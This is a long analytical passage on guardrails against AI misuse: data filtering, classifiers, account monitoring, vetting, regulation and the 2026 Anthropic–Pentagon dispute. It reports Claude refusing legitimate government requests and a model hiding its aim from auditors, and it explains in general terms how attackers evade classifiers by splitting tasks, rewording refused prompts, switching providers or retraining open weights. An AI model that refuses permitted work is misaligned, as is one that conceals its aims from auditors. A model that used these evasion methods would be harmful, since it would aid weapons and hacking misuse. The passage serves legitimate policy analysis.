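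Filtering lasts longer, but the resistance measured so far has limits. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining are about 0.05% of the 550 billion they used to train each model. The attack therefore used less than a thousandth of the original computing power, and a state or a large company could afford much more. A small group might find it harder to collect the text, since 300 million tokens would fill 3,000 books on dangerous biology at 100,000 tokens a book.

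That obstacle is smaller for models that work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. An attacker could download many of these genomes from public databases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites research in which retraining on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities.

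Before releasing a model, a developer can also test how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it for misuse. In 2025 OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because attackers will remove the refusals. But a developer can't anticipate every later retraining method, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model if someone finds a more effective method.

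AISI estimates that the best open models are also only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability. A closed model's refusals may therefore delay a patient attacker by only about half a year, unless developers of open models also keep dangerous abilities out of them. Not all of these developers try to do so. Beam's developers, for example, removed personal data and sexual content from its pretraining data but postponed filtering for particular harms.

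### Which misuses the model can recognise

Model-level guardrails are best suited to preventing misuse involving biological and chemical weapons. A request for help making a nerve agent is easy to recognise, and few honest users need the details. The most dangerous knowledge is also specialised enough to filter out without obvious damage to the rest of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour.

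Knowledge of hacking would be much harder to filter out of training data. Information about software flaws appears throughout ordinary programming manuals, forums and code, so a model trained without it would probably be a worse programmer and write less secure programs. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on refusals, which can stop a request for ransomware more easily than a request to find the flaw that lets the ransomware in.

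A request for help with an armed drone may show no sign of its purpose. An engineer might ask for a program that keeps a moving object in the centre of a camera's picture and steers towards it. The same program could help a film-maker follow a cyclist or an arms manufacturer hit a truck. A model can refuse if the engineer mentions a warhead, but an engineer who expects a refusal won't mention one. Filtering this knowledge out of the training data would mean removing much of robotics and computer vision, which no developer is likely to accept.

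OpenAI's 2025 rules on political manipulation show the limits of a model's guardrails when the harm depends on the audience. Under the rules, the model could not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts designed to stir up anti-government feeling among young Britons. OpenAI also anticipated that users might present a target's traits as their own and ask the model to change their mind, so it limited the model to general arguments in such cases. But the rules allowed persuasive writing for a broad audience, so a campaign could ask for a general speech and choose the recipients itself, or post the speech under 200 false names.

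The same rules stopped a model from compiling the home addresses of a company's employees, but let it turn a user-supplied list of former students into a table of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that users gain little when a model rearranges information they already have. That is sensible for a school secretary, but not for a security service that already holds the records of millions of people, because rearranging those records is most of the work of mass surveillance.

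Attackers can also split any of these projects into parts, as the state-linked hackers who used Claude Code did. Askell and Carlsmith hope Claude will notice such attempts if it treats each answer as a policy for everyone who might send the same message. This helps when one part is suspicious by itself, but not when every part is harmless, because the best policy is then to answer each one.

If an attacker divides a project into 20 parts and the model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each, the attacker has a 36% chance of getting all 20 answers on the first attempt. The attacker can also reword any refused requests or send them to another company's model. OpenAI's October 2026 rules forbid its models to get around a prohibition by delegating the task, but that doesn't help when the user divides the work. If each part arrives in a new conversation, no single conversation contains enough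 of the project for the model to recognise it.

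## Guardrails around the deployed model

A chatbot handles one conversation at a time and usually has no information about the person typing, but the company that runs it has the customer's payment details and a record of earlier conversations. The company can also close the account or put separate programs between the user and the model. These guardrails catch some requests that get past the model's training, but they raise false alarms, and some of them work only if the company stores what people write.

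### One request from start to finish

A person who asks an AI model how to grow a particular virus in larger quantities may work for a vaccine manufacturer or may want to hurt people.

She has to open an account before she can ask anything. This gives the provider her name, her bank card and perhaps her employer, which a filter couldn't work out from her question. But the provider doesn't yet know what she wants, and criminals can use stolen names and cards. Identity checks can also miss basic facts such as nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which meant that foreign nationals could not be given access. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

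Her question then goes to an input classifier, which can stop the exchange before the model responds. But vaccine developers ask the same question, so the classifier can't tell from the question alone whether the person asking it intends harm.

If the question passes the filter, the model can still refuse to answer. Unlike a filter, it can also ask what the user is working on, or explain the general principle and leave out the details.

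An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. This is the most direct check on uplift, because a question's wording, whether vague or alarming, doesn't reliably show how dangerous the answer will be.

The provider then stores the exchange so that software, and sometimes staff, can compare conversations over weeks and across accounts. She might ask about growing the virus on Monday and storing it on Wednesday. On Friday, a second account using the same bank card might ask about the ventilation of an office block. Each question might pass by itself, but the three together would raise concern.

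Finally, the provider can ban the user or report her to the authorities. Police can find out things the provider doesn't know, such as what she has bought and whether she has access to a laboratory. Providers can also pass on what they learn about methods of misuse. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before it publishes them.

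### Training a filter from a written list

A classifier needs examples to learn from, but a provider has few real conversations about building a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) got around this shortage by having language models write the examples.

The Anthropic researchers started with a plain-English list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. They called the list a constitution, but it is separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the list allowed high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but prohibited acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for both the allowed and forbidden categories. The researchers used software to translate and reword these examples and combine them with known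 jailbreaks, so that the filter would learn to recognise a subject in many forms. They added harmless text from contractors and trained a language model to tell allowed text from forbidden text.

The list includes allowed content to limit wrong refusals. A filter trained only to recognize nerve agent recipes might also block a chemistry lesson. The written list also makes the filter easier to change, since the developer can edit a category, generate new examples and retrain.

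Output classifiers have an additional difficulty, because users read an answer while the model is still writing it, and the classifier can't remove words they have already seen. After each token, the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. One was a strict prototype, which they invited 405 people to attack, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because a beginner needs many correct answers. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype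 also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

The second system was practical enough for everyday use. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though Anthropic found the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. This version was not tested in the 3,000 hours of attacks. Anthropic later acknowledged that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak of its first-generation classifiers.

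Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. First, they had one classifier judge each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless out of context. This worked better but took more computation. Next, they added a first classifier that needed little computation to check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. Then they replaced that first classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses the protected model's internal calculations. The model does those calculations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

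| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe as the first | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

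A serious weakness here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

The final system is clearly much cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

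No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage systems. Experts outside the programme did find some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar effort might succeed against the final version.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on which baseline is used. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues themselves measured 0.073% for the older design, and from that baseline refusals fell by only about a third.

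Even a successful jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two kinds of jailbreak. A beginner who gets past the filter may therefore receive a wrong answer without noticing, though better jailbreaks could reduce accuracy less.

### The base-rate problem

As with the political texts discussed earlier, a filter that looks for something rare mostly flags innocent people, even if it is very accurate. Take 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage of a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second stage checks whatever the first has flagged, and keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.)

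| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 99,999,900 | – |
| After the first stage | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second stage | about 94 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

If a staff member needs 15 minutes to review each flag, the first stage alone would require about 3,100 people working eight hours a day. Adding the second stage would reduce that to 34 people, but the system would miss another five harmful conversations.

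In this arrangement, the second stage can only remove flags, because it never receives the conversations the first stage missed. The first stage therefore has to be oversensitive. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. The system as a whole flagged 0.05%, which would be 50,000 out of 100 million conversations. Even if those included all 100 harmful ones, 499 out of every 500 flags would be wrong.

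The table also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, which is unlikely. The harmless conversations that the first stage flags will mostly be about viruses, poisons or hacking, and the second stage will wrongly flag many of them too. If it keeps 40% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 1%, about 40,000 remain and only one flag in about 430 is correct. A provider therefore has to measure the second stage's error rate on conversations that the first stage has flagged. Its error rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower and almost useless for predicting how many false alarms remain.

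Attackers also benefit when filters miss the same requests. Suppose a provider blocks an exchange if either of two filters flags it, and one filter misses 1% of harmful requests while the other misses 5%. If their misses are independent, only one harmful request in 2,000 gets past both. But if every request that gets past the better filter also gets past the other, one in 100 gets through, and the weaker filter adds nothing. Attackers push the rate towards this worse case because they keep trying until something gets past both filters, then reuse it.

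Cunningham and colleagues checked how closely their filters agreed on which jailbreak attempts looked most suspicious. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and together they stopped more attacks. This suggests that filters' mistakes are more independent when the filters use different information. But the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of examples, so a danger missing from the written list would probably get past all of them.

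### Blocking too much on purpose

A provider can accept more false alarms if each one disrupts the user less. When Fable 5's filters flag a question about biology or hacking, a less capable Claude model answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic therefore set these filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin".

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the margin was so wide that the filter blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company then rewrote the filter's list of rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. In tests, this sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model, which mostly helped people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because good and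 bad uses are hard to tell apart in those fields. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen, so the woman at the vaccine manufacturer would still have got the weaker model.

Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the filter gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. It says the incident that led to the June export controls was of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming.

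Anthropic loosened the filter for its next model. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that users may now look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits, and that programmers can expect about 60% fewer interruptions. So the company now openly allows most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained. This is a reasonable correction, but it shows how much a filter's strictness depends on the company's decision about what to allow.

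When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would make the model less effective for people who used it to develop competing models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions. Secrecy makes a filter harder to defeat because attackers can't tell when they have triggered it. But honest users can't tell either, so they can't complain about a mistake and may trust a bad answer.

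### Vetted users, staged release and withheld models

Some people need help that the filters block, so Anthropic offers Mythos versions of its models only to customers it has vetted. Its Cyber Verification Program is meant for people who defend computer systems, and its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, is meant for biologists. Vetted biologists get looser biology filters, but all other safeguards remain in place.

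Vetting uses evidence that no classifier can find in a question, such as whether the person works in a vaccine laboratory. It also excludes honest people who are hard to check. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it. A virologist in Nairobi or a self-employed security researcher could do equally useful work with it but would find it harder to get access.

An approved organisation can also employ a dangerous person. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Providers therefore have good reason to keep monitoring vetted users.

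In a staged release, a small group gets a model before everyone else. Mythos 5 went first to the members of Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair flaws in software. This gives defenders a head start and lets the provider learn how its safeguards fail while few people are using the model. A provider can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic had to do three days after releasing Fable 5. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement that ended the suspension a "fragile truce" between the company and the government.

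The strictest option is not to release a model. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already pushed back some launches. Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that this delay is meant to improve security and alignment.

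Delaying a product costs a company money, so the pause is fairly good evidence that Anthropic is worried about its filters. The pause also limits what anyone can conclude from the test results published in January, which covered weapons questions put to older models. A filter that fails once in 200,000 attempts may be good enough when the model provides little more than a textbook does, but not when a single answer that gets through could replace a team of specialists. Unless Anthropic publishes the standard its filters have to meet, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the pause ended because the filters improved or because a competitor released something first.

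### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence about filters comes from the companies that built them, but government institutes provide some independent evidence. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked versions of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues developed. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Such a test covers only the version of the filter in use that week, and a provider can change the settings at any time.

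People who have the same findings may still disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. In June the US government restricted a model over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what the user could do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A government could use such a scale to decide in advance when it would intervene.

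Outside evaluators who work inside a company can follow changes that a single test would miss. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Anthropic takes part voluntarily for now, but Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, as well as testing by government agencies or organisations those agencies license.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a minimum share of jailbreaks that a filter must stop. Several US states require companies to publish their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes, and California also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. These state laws help outsiders check whether a company is following its own safety plan, but a company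 with a weak plan can still comply. Anthropic argues that transparency is no longer enough.

Because of European rules, Anthropic now also puts an invisible watermark in the text its new models produce. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and some researchers can apply for a tool that detects it. This could help them expose an influence operation, but only if the operation used a watermarked model. The watermark doesn't identify the user.

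The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

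| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards and, if possible, have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have little to audit against. Financial auditors are also paid by the company they examine, but the law specifies what its accounts must contain. No comparable rules specify how well a misuse filter has to work.

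### Privacy, wrongful bans and displacement

To notice a harmful project that someone has spread over many conversations, a provider has to keep those conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and a thief or a government could get hold of the records. The software that searches them for a poisoner could just as easily search for people planning a protest. A provider can reduce these dangers by quickly deleting everything its filters haven't flagged, but then it loses the harmless-looking pieces it would need to recognise a larger plan.

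Many businesses refuse to let a provider keep their data, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This should work well when a bank wants to catch a rogue employee. If the customer itself is the attacker, its staff would be reviewing their own misuse, and only the automated checks would be left to catch it. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data.

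The base-rate problem leads to wrongful bans. If the provider in the example banned everyone whom both stages flagged, it would ban about 1,000 innocent people a day to stop 94 guilty ones. If human reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent, it would still ban 50 of them a day, or about 18,000 a year. Many would be toxicologists or security engineers, some of whom need the tool for their work. Guilty users can often open another account, which an honest person may not think to try. A classifier's flag may therefore justify withholding an answer, but a ban needs a human decision and a real chance to appeal. Reporting someone to the police needs even stronger evidence, such as a stated plan to hurt someone, because an innocent person could be investigated for asking a question.

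Displacement is the objection that people turned away by one provider will go to another. The June incident supports it, since Anthropic asked eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, to write the exploit demonstration, and all of them succeeded. Blocking Fable 5 from writing it probably prevented few attacks, if any, and inconvenienced honest programmers. The objection is much weaker for abilities that only the best models have. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else, so someone it turned away would have had only weaker help until competitors caught up.

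Competitors can catch up faster by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. According to Anthropic, they often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts, and the resulting model may have no adequate safeguards. A provider that doesn't monitor its accounts may therefore help create an unguarded alternative to its own model, which makes its filters less useful.

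## Limits on military and government users

An AI company that sells to a defence ministry usually loosens many of the guardrails it applies to the public, because the ministry has lawful reasons to plan cyberattacks and read intercepted messages. The ministry also often runs the model on a classified network that the company can't see, so the main limit left is a promise in a contract. In 2026, a dispute over two such promises led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, and two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether it could.

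### Why contracts do most of the work

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the version sold to the general public. Anthropic adjusted the agency's access. The company makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes what protects Anthropic's Claude Gov models from misuse. Anthropic trains them to follow human values, as it does the public version. The public version also has filters that can intervene during a conversation, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The last layer is a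 usage policy, and by January 2026 the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Training can't easily replace such a policy, because requests that serve a weapon or surveillance system often look harmless, as described earlier. A contract can forbid a purpose because it binds the people who know the purpose. For example, it can prohibit firing on a target that only the software has chosen, even though the software receives the same picture whether or not an officer checks its answer. However, the people who know the purpose are also the ones who might break the contract.

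### From bans to "any lawful use"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military uses. The company then narrowed this to a ban on developing weapons or harming people, and by December it was working with the arms manufacturer Anduril on defences against drones. Anthropic introduced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies in June 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors that November. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

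Five months later the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. By then the companies were competing for military work and could negotiate only which exceptions to keep.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so the supplier's own rules can't add further restrictions.

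### The ultimatum

The Pentagon had already told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions before Claude could join a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the warfare restriction because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

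Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that someone might sabotage, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

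Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access demanded. Earlier that month, the Pentagon's spokesman had said the department had no interest in either of the two uses. If so, the dispute was more about whether a supplier could write the limit into a contract than about any planned operation.

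On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm supplying boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Yet Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

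The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It was based mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Michael had three main complaints besides the refused clause. One was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Another concerned an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation, which media reports identified as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

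Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December meeting, the company had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask. This offer would have loosened the restrictions, but it was a poor one because an officer under missile attack can't wait for a software company to answer the phone.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and only an appeals court in Washington can review a designation under one of them. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and decided to make the relief permanent.

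Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained in a memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years without anyone calling the company a security risk. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

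The evidence undercut the Pentagon's main technical fear, that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a military system, it can't change the model or shut it down. It can only supply a new version, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government dropped its claim about interference and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

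That is a reasonable worry about any AI model. In the auditing experiment described earlier, a team that could only talk to a model failed to find its hidden aim. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque models, so its only remaining reason for treating Anthropic differently was that it no longer trusted the company.

Lin also decided that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law she applied, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her view, an open disagreement about contract terms did not pose that risk. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against several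 agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges reasoned that a suspension would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war, according to the order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. At oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

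The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, applied section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government technology. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny its function. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority found this sufficient because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

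In response to the argument that Anthropic can't change a delivered model, the majority said that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber", so it will want newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each of those in training. The judges also noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing government work more than once. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, at least on the California record, because the only such incident Lin describes, the one at the disease agency, involved the public version of Claude.

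Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means secret, hostile acts. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Her reading seems better, because every software company decides what its product will do. On the majority's reading, almost any of them could qualify as a risk once it refuses to remove a limit.

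### How both rulings can stand

| | California (Lin) | Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
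| When notice was due | Before the government acted | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

Much of the contrast comes from the different definitions. Suppose a company openly builds a height limit into its drone software and refuses to remove it. The company isn't an adversary and has subverted nothing, so section 3252 doesn't apply. But it deliberately designed the software to deny its customer a function, which is enough under section 4713 as the majority reads it. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

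The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Formally, the two courts judged different acts, and only Lin had to rule on the president's order and the ban on all commercial dealings. But Hegseth made both designations at the same time and drew on the same memo for both. He is unlikely to have signed one to punish a critic and the other purely because of a contract term. Appeals from California go to a different appeals court, so neither court can overrule the other, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to choose between their findings.

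For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. Other agencies currently can't rely on the president's order to ban Claude. Even the scope of the Pentagon's exclusion is arguable. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers said the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop a contractor from writing military software with an ordinary Claude licence.

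Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, whether the government may lawfully use AI to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans, or whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model without its usual limits. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy anything, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

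Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians also urged the court to rehear the case (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

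The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the extracts it published, the military may use its models for "all lawful purposes", and a model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced a further clause barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers.

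The weapons clause adds little by itself, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive wouldn't apply. That could matter because the president ordered an update in June. The surveillance clause is stronger, since it seems to cover purchases that current law may allow. But the word "intentionally" could still allow a search that sweeps up Americans by accident.

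On surveillance, OpenAI appears to have obtained written terms close to what Anthropic had asked for. This somewhat supports Lin's view that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's public stance as well as its terms. But OpenAI had also accepted the general principle of lawful use, which Anthropic had not, and outsiders have seen only parts of the contract.

Google reportedly agreed in April 2026 that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The reported text describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. The wording therefore seems more like a shared expectation than a limit Google could enforce. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February.

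### Three ways to enforce a limit

OpenAI says its agreement is safer than a usage policy alone because it combines three protections: the contract, cloud-only deployment with filters that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI employees with security clearances who stay involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just won business he had lost, but it is fair to ask what each protection could detect.

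| Means | What it can prevent | Can it detect a breach on a classified network? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract language | Uses that the customer's own lawyers agree are forbidden | No, unless someone on the inside reports it |
| Cloud-only deployment with the provider's filters | Running the model on board a weapon; requests that reveal a forbidden purpose | Sometimes, if someone can read the alerts |
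| Provider's staff in the loop | Misuse that a well-informed person would recognise | Yes, if the staff can see the requests and know what they are for |

A contract gives an AI provider grounds to object or stop supplying its model, but only after the provider learns of a breach. If soldiers use an Anthropic model to pick targets, and the model runs on a network the company can't see, they could break its usage policy for years without Anthropic finding out.

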